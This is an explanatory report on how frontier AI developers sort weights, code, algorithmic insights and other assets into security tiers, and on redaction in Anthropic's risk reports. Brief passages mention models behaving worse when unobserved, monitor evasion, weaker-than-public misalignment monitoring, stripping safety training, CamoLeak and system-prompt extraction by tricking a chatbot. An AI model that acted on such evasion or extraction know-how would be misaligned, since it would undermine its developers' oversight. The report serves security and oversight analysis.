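# How frontier AI developers sort their assets into protection tiers

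## What protection tiers are and why a developer needs several

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Some of its secrets would be very valuable to a rival firm, a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. It cannot guard everything as heavily as it can guard a few things, so it sorts its assets into protection tiers. Each tier is a class of assets that the developer must guard to the same standard. The assets come in roughly six kinds, which differ considerably in size, location and how many employees need them for their work.

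Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds the file can run the model and alter it. Frontier weights take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). They mostly sit on servers in data centres, though Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on AI security, said in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept them on laptops. Weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (both now several generations old), against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and RAND notes that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. A developer may therefore need to give one weight file its heaviest protection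 and another on the same server none.

Source code covers the programs that prepare data, train models, serve them to customers and make up the products around them. Much of it is ordinary software, but some of it took years to build. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its report on weights. Developers also leak code by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed the source code of its coding application, Claude Code, one of several lapses listed in the 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

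An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems and is not public, such as a better way to clean training data or a trick that makes a trained model reason more reliably. It can exist in code, a design document, a chat message and a researcher's head all at once. According to Thiergart, such secrets "can be even just a couple lines of code."

Datasets include the text, images and recordings used in training, human ratings of model answers, and customer uploads. A developer often scrapes or buys its training data from sources that others can also use, which limits its control over that data, but other parts of its datasets exist nowhere else. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals who broke into the AI infrastructure company in October 2026 took datasets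 as well as billing records.

Evaluation results record what a developer's tests found. Many are harmless scores that appear in press releases. Others come from tests of dangerous abilities. For example, a developer may give a model extra training on biological data to learn how much it could help someone with bad intentions. The write-up of such a test can contain the prompts that worked.

Strategic plans cover release dates, research priorities, purchases of computing power and negotiating positions. Few of them would help anyone build a weapon, but a competitor would want to read them, and they can leak through conversation as easily as through files. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials allege that the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, as ABC News reported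 in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

### Sensitivity, attackers and controls

When people discuss how "secure" an asset should be, they often conflate how sensitive it is, which attacker it must withstand, and which controls would stop that attacker.

An asset's sensitivity depends on whom a leak would hurt, how badly, and whether anyone could repair the damage. It varies with the state of the world as well as the asset, so a technique that three competitors have already found is not very sensitive. Sensitivity has nothing to do with how well the asset is currently protected, and little to do with how easy it is to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and its ease of defence. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which was enormously valuable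 and compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

The attacker is the opponent the developer has decided it should be able to stop. This opponent can differ for two equally sensitive assets, because a foreign intelligence service may want one and have no use for the other.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that use AI, recommends encrypting weights, limiting access by role and storing the weights on servers instead of local devices. A developer can adopt all of these controls without knowing which attackers they would stop. The right controls also depend on the form of the asset. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building slows the theft of several terabytes of weights, but it does not stop an employee from memorising a two-sentence secret.

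A developer assigns each asset to a protection tier based on how sensitive it is and who is likely to target it. Each tier specifies the attacker its assets must withstand, and the security team then works out which controls will achieve that for an asset of a given form. If a company instead defines its tiers as lists of controls, nobody can tell whether "confidential, encrypted, manager approval required" is meant to stop an amateur hacker or a military cyber unit.

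### RAND's scale of attackers and levels

The scale in RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public attempt to fill in that middle step for AI. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

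| Attacker class | What the operation is roughly comparable to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
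| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

To assign controls to levels, RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then placed each control in the lowest level at which the attack it blocks becomes feasible for the matching class, and adjusted the result through further rounds with the experts. For instance, RAND lists encryption from SL1 and requires storing weights only on servers at SL2. A developer that followed only the lifecycle guide's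 recommendations would therefore be near the bottom of the scale.

Insiders enter the scale only at OC3, so a company at SL2 has no particular defence against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The claims also weaken at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, so the upper levels are best read as informed guesses. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop everybody, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

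The labels in the "typical attackers" column have also become dated. Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, expected in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models would empower attackers with fewer resources. By June 2026 this was happening. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026), the head of an industry body for AI developers, described relatively unskilled criminals profitably building and selling ransomware that AI had written. The scale still works, because RAND defined each class by what an operation is comparable to, not by how many people carry it out. One person with good AI agents may now be an OC3 attacker, and a developer that assumes hobbyists are OC1 will choose too little protection.

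The scale has a larger limit: RAND built it for weights alone. The report excluded source code, training data and model architecture, partly because weights are easier to guard. Weights are huge, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and most employees who use a model never need to read the file itself. A model's architecture is a much smaller piece of information, and many researchers and engineers must know it. A level on this scale therefore has a clear meaning for weights, but for a research memo or a customer list, the security team can use it only to identify which attacker to worry about, not to decide what to do. RAND's 2026 report defines matching insight security levels for algorithmic insights, using the same five attacker classes. Neither report covers datasets, evaluation results or plans.

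### Why one level for everything fails

No single level of protection works well for all of a developer's assets, although using one would be simpler because nobody would have to classify the assets or risk classifying them wrongly.

If the developer sets it high, it needs many layers of security. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Besides buying equipment, a company at SL4 has to accept losses in productivity and convenience so that its security team can inspect by hand whatever an attacker could still reach. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" for anyone. These burdens grow when the asset is knowledge that researchers use all day, because protecting it means restricting what they may say, where they may work and sometimes where they may travel. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization common in US government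 programmes, where staff see only the information on their own list, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was both necessary and burdensome, but they could not settle whether particular secrets were worth it. The answer depends on the asset, so a developer has good reason to decide separately for each one.

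If a developer protects all its assets at one low level, it exposes the few whose loss it can never undo. After its breaches, Fireworks began revoking the stolen credentials, and a revoked credential is useless to a thief, but nobody can revoke a stolen copy of a weight file. The thief can strip out the safety training, as Thiergart pointed out, and can run the model without monitoring or pass it on to others. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

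Protecting everything at one middle level would burden staff and still leave the most valuable assets exposed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, and Thiergart guessed a year earlier that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, and Thiergart noted that the companies do not publish this information. A company at SL3 already has an insider-threat programme and tight control over who can access the weights, but a competent intelligence agency could probably still steal them in a routine operation. The commentary proposes leaving most of the company at its current level and first raising protection around the riskiest models in internal use, to a level that would stop attackers at OC4 or above. This argument for tiers is practical, since proposals that ignore the burden security places on staff tend not to be adopted.

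Still, the case for uniform protection has some merit, because attackers go around strong defences. RAND warned that one forgotten, less secure copy of the weights defeats all the protection on the main copy. A low-tier document that describes how the weight servers are guarded could also help an attacker reach them. Having several tiers therefore works only if every copy of an asset stays in the same tier as the original, and if anything that would help someone gain access to a high-tier asset is also in a high tier.

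In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a developer might hold its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2 because it judges that adversaries are likelier to target the weights. This developer expects to stop most standard operations by intelligence agencies against its weights, and it accepts that a crime syndicate or a disgruntled researcher could steal its insights. The example is hypothetical, and RAND does not recommend it. It shows that a developer can consider two assets equally sensitive and still protect them at different levels, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target one of them.

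To reach a split like that on purpose, a developer has to work in a sensible order. It lists its assets, including copies and knowledge that exists only in people's heads. It decides what the tiers are for, because the same assets can rank differently depending on whether the goal is to protect the company's lead or the public. Only then can it estimate how much harm each loss would do and how valuable each stolen asset would be to a rival. It checks whether items that look harmless individually reveal something sensitive when combined. It also checks outside standards, laws and its own published commitments. At many companies, those commitments require stronger protection once a model crosses a capability threshold, which is a set level of dangerous ability. The developer then assigns the tiers and keeps reviewing them, since a model that led the field when it got its tier may have open-weight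 equals a year later.

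## Listing the assets and choosing what to label

Before listing its assets, a developer has to decide what counts as one asset. If it enters "our flagship model" as a single item, a dozen different weight files end up in the same tier. If it enters every file separately, the list runs to millions of lines and nobody will maintain it. A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts might need different tiers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the top of RAND's scale, has a similar rule for suppliers, under which the company lists them in as much detail as it needs to judge how critical each one is.

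The draft also offers a starting list of what an adversary would want: the most capable models, the research and software that would help someone build comparable ones, and the models' inputs and outputs. Outputs matter partly because a rival can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The keys that decrypt the weights belong on the list too, in the same tier as the weights.

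The security team can find many assets by searching the company's systems, but it will miss many others if it searches only the official ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention local copies on personal devices, chat logs, email attachments, abandoned code repositories, and drafts of conference talks and grant applications. The team also has to interview researchers, and it should ask about failures as well as successes, since a list of failed approaches would save a rival from trying them.

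Each entry needs an owner, a list of the forms and places in which the asset exists, and a note of who needs it for their work. The finished inventory would help a thief find the company's assets, so it needs heavy protection too. Where a company compartmentalizes its secrets and gives each compartment a code name, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would treat the key to those names as sensitive, and an inventory reveals more than that key.

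### One model, many weight files

The finished model is the version that customers use. A thief who steals it has a working system straight away, so it is a natural reference point for ranking the developer's other weight files.

During training, a developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include these among the extra copies that may have weaker protection than the original. An early checkpoint may be nearly worthless, while one from the last day is almost the finished model, and usually nobody has tested either for dangerous abilities. RAND suggested in its 2024 report that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until they have assessed them. For checkpoints, this would mean starting every snapshot in the tier the developer expects the finished model to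 need. The developer can later move the early ones down or, better, delete them.

Some versions of a model lack safety training, the stage that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Every model starts out this way, and developers may also keep a version that complies with everything to test what the model can do. Stealing one of these instead of the finished model gains a skilled thief little, because they can remove the safety training anyway, but it helps an unskilled thief more. These versions therefore need at least the finished model's tier. A version with extra training on biological data, for example, may need a higher tier because it can have dangerous abilities that the finished model lacks. That version would still need protection even if the developer released the finished model's weights to everyone.

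Developers also distill their own models, training a small model on a large one's outputs to get something cheaper to run. The small model is usually less capable, which is a reason to put it in a lower tier, but it is also much easier to steal. Thiergart and colleagues rely on hardware that caps how fast data can leave the network holding the weights. Suppose a developer sets the cap so that copying out a two-terabyte model would take a year. At that rate, about 5.5 gigabytes a day, a 20-gigabyte distilled model could be copied out in about four days. They acknowledge in their draft that the cap assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that developers need other controls when they aren't.

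A retired model's abilities are worth little to a thief once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, but its design may still be valuable. RAND noted in 2024 that an attacker might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. If the developer's current model uses the same unpublished architecture, the retired model's weights have to stay in the architecture's tier instead of moving to the bottom one.

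Under the draft SL5 standard, the developer itself designates which models get the heaviest protection, and it can run lower-risk models outside the isolated networks that hold the designated models' weights. It should designate specific versions, not product names, so that an engineer who wants to move a checkpoint to a cheaper server doesn't have to guess whether the designation covers it.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

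Weights at least come as files. For insights, the developer first has to know what qualifies. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition, the material improvement that makes something an insight can be in an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar features. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. They sort insights into three categories by the stage at which they apply:

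- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. One example is the finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers with a fixed budget of computation should often use more data instead of building a larger model.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.
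- Inference insights make a trained model cheaper to run or better at its task. Quantization does the former by storing the weights at lower numerical precision.

All three examples are public now, so they need no protection. The categories also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation as an inference insight in one place and as a training insight in another. The categories are a useful checklist when the security team interviews researchers, but a developer should not assign tiers by category.

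The definition excludes computing power, raw datasets and the models themselves. A new method of cleaning data is therefore an insight, but the cleaned dataset is a separate asset with its own entry. The definition also excludes general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's weights), unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. The developer decides how large an improvement has to be to count as material. RAND deliberately takes no position on which insights deserve protection.

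Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe insights by six properties. Four of them affect how hard an insight is to defend.

Size is how much information someone would have to carry away. One person can memorise a new prompt format, but not a large training pipeline, so small insights are harder to secure.

Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some secrets to itself, but other secrets have to reach engineers and IT staff before the company can use them, and each additional person could leak them.

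Medium is where the insight exists, whether in code, weights, slides for executives or someone's memory, and it determines which attacks could work. A hacker can copy a slide deck, but an adversary has to talk to someone to learn what they remember.

Observability is whether outsiders can detect the insight from the product. They may work out part of a model's architecture from its outputs, response times and published test scores. The idea of a model that reasons before answering was easy to notice and copy, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. RAND treats observability as a matter of defence, but it also affects how much secrecy is worth, because a developer gains little by restricting access to documents about a technique that competitors can infer from its product within weeks.

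The remaining two properties affect an insight's value to an adversary. Transferability is how easily the insight works on other model families, hardware or tasks. A thief with different chips may have no use for a trick that depends on the developer's chips. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which can range from weeks to years. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently.

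An inventory should record value and difficulty of protection separately, so that a valuable secret that fits in two sentences does not end up in a low tier just because it is hard to protect. Transferability and shelf life do not account for danger to the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that a developer has to weigh an insight's potential to enable harmful capabilities, but they do not try to measure that potential.

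### One training recipe in three forms

To illustrate how insights move around a company, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a developer with a proprietary training recipe. This combination of techniques and settings lets the developer reach a given level of capability with much less computation than its competitors need. The recipe exists in at least three forms, which leak in different ways.

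| Form | Where it exists | How it could leak | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The team's repository, engineers' local copies, old experimental branches | A hacker copies it from a laptop | Restricting access to the repository; blocking transfers to unapproved devices |
| Document | Design notes, slides, chat messages | A colleague forwards it to a large group | Sensitivity labels; watermarks; few printed copies |
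| Memory | The researchers who developed it, and colleagues they told | Someone draws it out in conversation at a conference, or a researcher joins a competitor | Telling fewer people; training staff to recognise such approaches; confidentiality agreements |

This is why RAND does not match individual controls to types of insight. A rule such as "for training recipes, restrict the repository" would protect the code but not stop a researcher from describing the recipe in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such a mapping "both incomplete and potentially misleading". Their insight security levels instead set out a full range of measures for each class of attacker, and a developer applies those measures to the insight in all its forms.

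The inventory therefore has one entry for the recipe, with one tier and a list of its forms. The code may contain only the final settings, while the design notes explain why they work and the researchers remember what failed. Giving all three forms the same tier is the safer default. A developer could put the least informative form in a lower tier, but it would have to be confident that nobody could reconstruct the rest from it.

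### Labelling files or labelling information

Staff and software need a way to identify which tier applies to the asset they are handling. The developer can label files or the information in them.

File labels are attractive because software can enforce them. In the systems that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a tag on each file records its sensitivity and compartment, and the operating system blocks users from saving the file in an unapproved folder or syncing it to an outside cloud service. But people can easily copy the contents without the tag. In the example of the training recipe, a researcher on another team, Dr Chen, asks how the recipe depends on the mix of training data. A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. Even if the original document had carried the highest label, the pasted text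 would probably have carried none.

AI coding assistants can create unlabelled copies without anyone intending it. An assistant with access to the whole codebase may reproduce part of the recipe in a suggestion to an engineer who isn't allowed to open the recipe's repository. Outsiders can also exploit these tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that allowed attackers to extract source code from private repositories. Researchers demonstrated it in 2025.

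The usual rule for summaries, transcripts, exports and other derived files is that each new file takes the highest label among its sources. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, similarly recommends that AI outputs should generally get the same classification as the input data, so an AI summary of a restricted memo would be restricted too.

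Software is only beginning to automate this. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) describes a feature, launched in mid-2026, that lets recordings, transcripts and notes inherit their meeting's label. It is off by default, so a company that doesn't change the settings still depends on staff to label each transcript by hand. Microsoft also told administrators that users may be able to override the inherited label. For companies facing intelligence agencies, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stricter method called taint tracking, in which the operating system tags any file derived from a sensitive one and restricts where users can save it. Taint tracking still fails if someone reads the file and retypes the main point on a phone.

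Inheritance can also produce the wrong label, sometimes one that is too high. Chen needed only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varied with the data, which the other team could have written without revealing any of the techniques. If nobody has the authority to give such a summary a lower label, more and more of the company's documents end up in the top tier and staff stop taking the label seriously. The inventory should therefore name someone who can approve a lower label after checking the content.

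In other cases the inherited label is too low. If a developer trains a frontier model largely on public text, the weights would inherit a public label. Other combinations of harmless items can also be more sensitive than their parts. Models therefore need their own assessment, with the labels of their training data as a minimum. That minimum matters when a company trains a model on its own design notes, because the model may repeat them to users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing any such use of highly sensitive insights and keeping the resulting model within the same security boundary as the notes.

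To apply any of these rules, the developer has to know which assets were derived from which. NSA and its partners recommend logging the path that data takes through an AI system, storing altered data as new entries with the changes documented, and tracking which training data went into each line of models. They are concerned mainly with tampering, but a developer could use the same records to find every file derived from an asset when that asset moves to a different tier.

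Labelling a container, such as a shared folder or team site, takes less effort than labelling each document, but it does not always label the documents inside. In Microsoft's widely used office software, documents do not inherit the label of the site that holds them, according to Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to protect collaborative workspaces (groups and sites)*. They therefore get none of the encryption or markings that the label would apply to a file. Many employees assume that a document in a "restricted" site is itself restricted, but someone who downloads it and emails it is sending an unlabelled file.

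Containers that hold items of differing sensitivity are even harder to label. If a repository holds one secret training script among hundreds of routine ones, a label strict enough for the secret script shuts out engineers who need the routine code, while a looser label exposes the secret. When a user uploads a document whose label is higher than the site's, Microsoft's software records the event and sends an email, but this helps only if the document is labeled and somebody acts on the email. Moving the sensitive item to its own container is usually better.

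Labelling the information itself avoids several of these problems, because the rule then applies to every copy, whatever its form. Governments already treat classified information this way. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the US classification system, confirmed in a notice to federal agencies that the existing rules apply to AI tools. Staff may not enter classified information into an internet-connected AI system, whether they upload a marked document or type a sentence from memory.

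People have to recognise the information without a marking to prompt them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that researchers may not know which technical details are secret and which they could publish, and that former employees may not realise that what they remember is proprietary. A label such as "the training recipe is restricted" does not help much, because researchers must still decide whether it covers the batch size. The inventory entry should list the specific facts. It might put the recipe's settings and the reasons they work in the top tier, mark the recipe's existence as internal, and allow anyone to say that the company filters its training data. Staff can then use that list to label files and folders, and a researcher preparing a conference talk can check the slides against it.

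## Deciding whether tiers protect the company or the public

An inventory entry can list exactly which facts about a training recipe are secret without giving the reason. The developer may want to protect its business, because a rival with the recipe would catch up sooner, or to protect the public, because the recipe would help someone build a model that is dangerous if misused. The two reasons lead to the same tier for many assets but to very different tiers for others, so a developer that considers only one will protect some assets too heavily and others too lightly.

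### Trade secrets and the owner's loss

An established body of law covers the commercial reason for protection. Under US federal statute, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and its secrecy gives it actual or potential independent economic value. Other people who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it out readily by proper means. Nearly any technical or business information can qualify, and the owner does not have to register it. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a rival does not steal a trade secret by working out a technique from the developer's product.

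The law firm Steptoe counts model weights, training datasets, safety guardrails and system prompts (the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's first message) among the "crown jewels" that AI developers can often protect as trade secrets. A court deciding whether something qualifies considers how much the secrecy was worth to the company and how carefully the company maintained it, but not public safety.

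The test also gives a company's lawyers a reason to label files widely. They cannot know which file someone will steal years later, and if that file has no label, the thief's lawyers can argue that the company never treated it as secret. An unnecessary label does the company little harm in court. Steptoe similarly argues that even if an attacker gets past filters and query limits, those controls could help show that the company meant the information to be secret and took reasonable steps to protect it.

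But the measures only have to be reasonable, and a company can often meet that standard with confidentiality agreements, passwords and access lists, which would hardly slow an intelligence agency down. So a company that follows its lawyers' incentives tends to label almost everything and protect it moderately, while someone worried about weapons would want a short list of assets under very heavy protection. Wide labelling has limits even as a legal strategy, because a company that sues must identify the particular secrets it lost, and stamping every page "confidential" doesn't identify them.

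The law can punish theft severely once the thief is caught, but it can't undo the copying. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had taken confidential files about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers while involved with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the contents of internal files into a notes application on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Any label on the original files would not have carried over to the PDFs. Ding began copying in 2022 and was arrested in March 2024. Prosecutors had to prove that the files held trade secrets and that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google, but not that the files could harm anyone besides the company.

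A civil case over a medical AI assistant left open whether coaxing a secret out of a chatbot is an improper way to get it. OpenEvidence, which makes the assistant, accused people connected with a competitor, Doximity, of trying to trick the assistant into revealing its system prompt. According to Steptoe, the defendants admitted to causing queries about the prompt but argued that it was not secret because any member of the public could have asked the same thing. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. In a separate suit, OpenEvidence alleged that a different company had used more than 600 tailored questions to build an imitation of its model. It did not claim trade secret theft, and Steptoe suspects this is because anyone can observe a model's answers. A developer therefore has little commercial reason to put a system prompt in a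 high tier if customers can extract it by asking.

### Harm to people outside the company

Tiers meant to protect the public need to reflect how much harm an asset could cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, includes an industry-wide recommendation for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, the developer of such a model should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. This applies regardless of the weights' market value.

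A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protecting such a model. Suppose the theft of an old model would cost the company $2 million in business and create a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage to others. The expected harm to others is then $10 million. The company would pay at most $2 million to prevent the theft, although prevention is worth $12 million to the company and the public combined. Real figures would be much harder to estimate. The company would also bear some of the damage through lawsuits and new regulation, but its incentive would still be too weak unless it expected to pay for nearly all of the harm.

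The two reasons for secrecy also differ in who should be able to lift it. Commercial secrets belong to the company, which may choose to publish a profitable technique to attract good researchers. It has no comparable right to accept a risk of mass casualties on other people's behalf. An executive can reasonably remove a commercial label without anyone else's approval, but removing a safety label should require the agreement of someone whose job does not depend on selling the model.

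### Four assets, each scored twice

A developer can separate the two reasons for protecting an asset by giving it one score for potential loss to the company and another for potential harm to others. The table gives one example for each combination of high and low scores.

| | Small loss to the company | Large loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm to others** | An obsolete model with extra training on biological data | The current frontier model |
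| **Little harm to others** | A method for testing whether models deceive | A technique that makes models cheaper to serve |

Suppose researchers gave the obsolete model its extra training two years ago for a test. No customer ever used it, and anyone can now download models as capable as the ordinary version. If the developer considered only commercial value, it might leave the model on an archive server with old marketing files. But the downloadable models lack the extra training, so a thief would gain weapons help that is not otherwise freely available. The obsolete model therefore belongs in the same tier as the frontier model, unless the developer chooses to delete it. It can move to a lower tier once open-weight models give the same help, because the marginal risk (the harm that a theft would add) is then small.

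The serving technique is the opposite case. If a developer spends $500 million a year on computation to answer its customers, a technique that cuts the bill by 4 per cent saves it $20 million, and a rival of the same size would save as much by stealing it. A realistic estimate of the technique's commercial value would need more than this calculation. The theft would give the rival's models no new abilities. Someone with a dangerous model could use the technique to run a few more copies, but that is a weak reason to give it the protection that help with weapons deserves. A tier that stops industrial spies and disgruntled employees is probably enough, and the company can decide for itself whether to pay for more.

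The frontier model is both commercially valuable and dangerous to the public if stolen, so the developer can put it in the top tier without deciding which reason matters more. It should still record both reasons, because the model may lose its commercial value in a few months, when a rival releases something better, while remaining more dangerous than any model available for download. If the entry lists only the commercial reason, someone will probably move the weights to a cheaper, less secure server once that value is gone.

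The testing method should probably not be secret. Suppose it reveals whether a model behaves worse when it has no sign that anyone is watching. If competitors adopted the method, the developer would lose few sales and the public would be safer. Keeping it secret would therefore harm the public, and a scoring system that counts only the damage from leaks would miss that harm. The developer might still keep the exact test questions secret, because published questions could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

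Some safety methods do have commercial value, however. A filter that blocks weapons questions without annoying ordinary users is a selling point, so a company may prefer to keep it secret, even though publishing it would serve public safety. Scoring the commercial and public interests separately cannot settle which should take priority. If a developer has told the public that its tiers exist for safety, it would be hard to justify keeping such a filter from other developers.

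For most assets, then, the higher of the two scores can set the tier, as long as the entry records which one did.

### Redacting for competitors and redacting for safety

Anthropic's policy treats protecting the company and protecting the public as separate reasons for withholding information. The company has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and how it addresses the danger. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists four grounds for removing material from the public version of the report, though the list is not exhaustive. They are legal obligations, personal privacy, intellectual property and public safety. The intellectual property ground covers technical details of models and training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information. The public safety ground covers information that someone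 could exploit to cause harm.

Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". It does not promise to say which ground for redaction it relied on, so readers may never learn whether a missing paragraph would have helped a competitor or a terrorist.

The policy also requires that at least 200 employees get the final report without redactions and that all staff with regular clearance get a version with few. When Anthropic brings in outside reviewers under the policy's full procedure, it may redact their copy only to obey the law or preserve its own legal rights, such as the right to treat the redacted material as confidential. It expects such redactions to be uncommon, and it rules out withholding material from reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Trade secret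 law should rarely justify a redaction, since an owner can normally share a secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing its legal protection.

The reviewers then say publicly whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions and whether the redactions balance the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. They also say whether any missing material bears on their own disagreements with Anthropic. This is especially useful to outsiders because reviewers can describe how much a redaction matters without revealing the redacted material.

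Anthropic must have outsiders review what it has redacted only if a covered model has crossed the policy's capability threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a public reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The redactions count as heavy if the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust considers them so. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, the company decides whether to hold one.

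### When a secrecy label hides a risk

Critics of this kind of secrecy argue that nobody can challenge evidence they have not seen. The company chooses what to remove and has an incentive to remove whatever looks bad. Even an employee acting in good faith can label a paragraph about a failed safeguard confidential, because such paragraphs usually contain technical detail. Outsiders then see a stronger safety case than the full evidence supports.

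In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

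This is good evidence that redactions can mislead, because the withheld examples changed the opinion of people who knew the subject well. It doesn't show bad faith, since Anthropic may have had a sound safety reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of what a monitor misses could help an insider or a model evade it.

A second assessment, a few weeks later, involved information that competitors would want. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help other developers move faster.

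According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would be very useful to a rival, and also to anyone trying to check METR's main estimate. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One of the ways a model can cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research centers on a doubling of the pace with automation as a plausible cause, so some of Anthropic's most valuable commercial secrets were also some of the best evidence about risk.

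Anthropic's explanation does not make clear whether it meant to protect its lead or the public. Helping other developers would reduce the company's lead, and it could also endanger the public if those developers were less careful. Both concerns are legitimate, but they justify different amounts of secrecy. If the worry is commercial, Anthropic could reasonably give up some advantage so that outsiders can check an important claim. Publishing would be harder to justify if it made an accident more likely.

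Defenders of redaction reply that a company can show the evidence it withholds from the public to vetted reviewers, who promise to keep it confidential and then publish their conclusions. METR's October review supports both this reply and the criticism, because the public learned about the weaker monitoring only after METR had seen the withheld examples.

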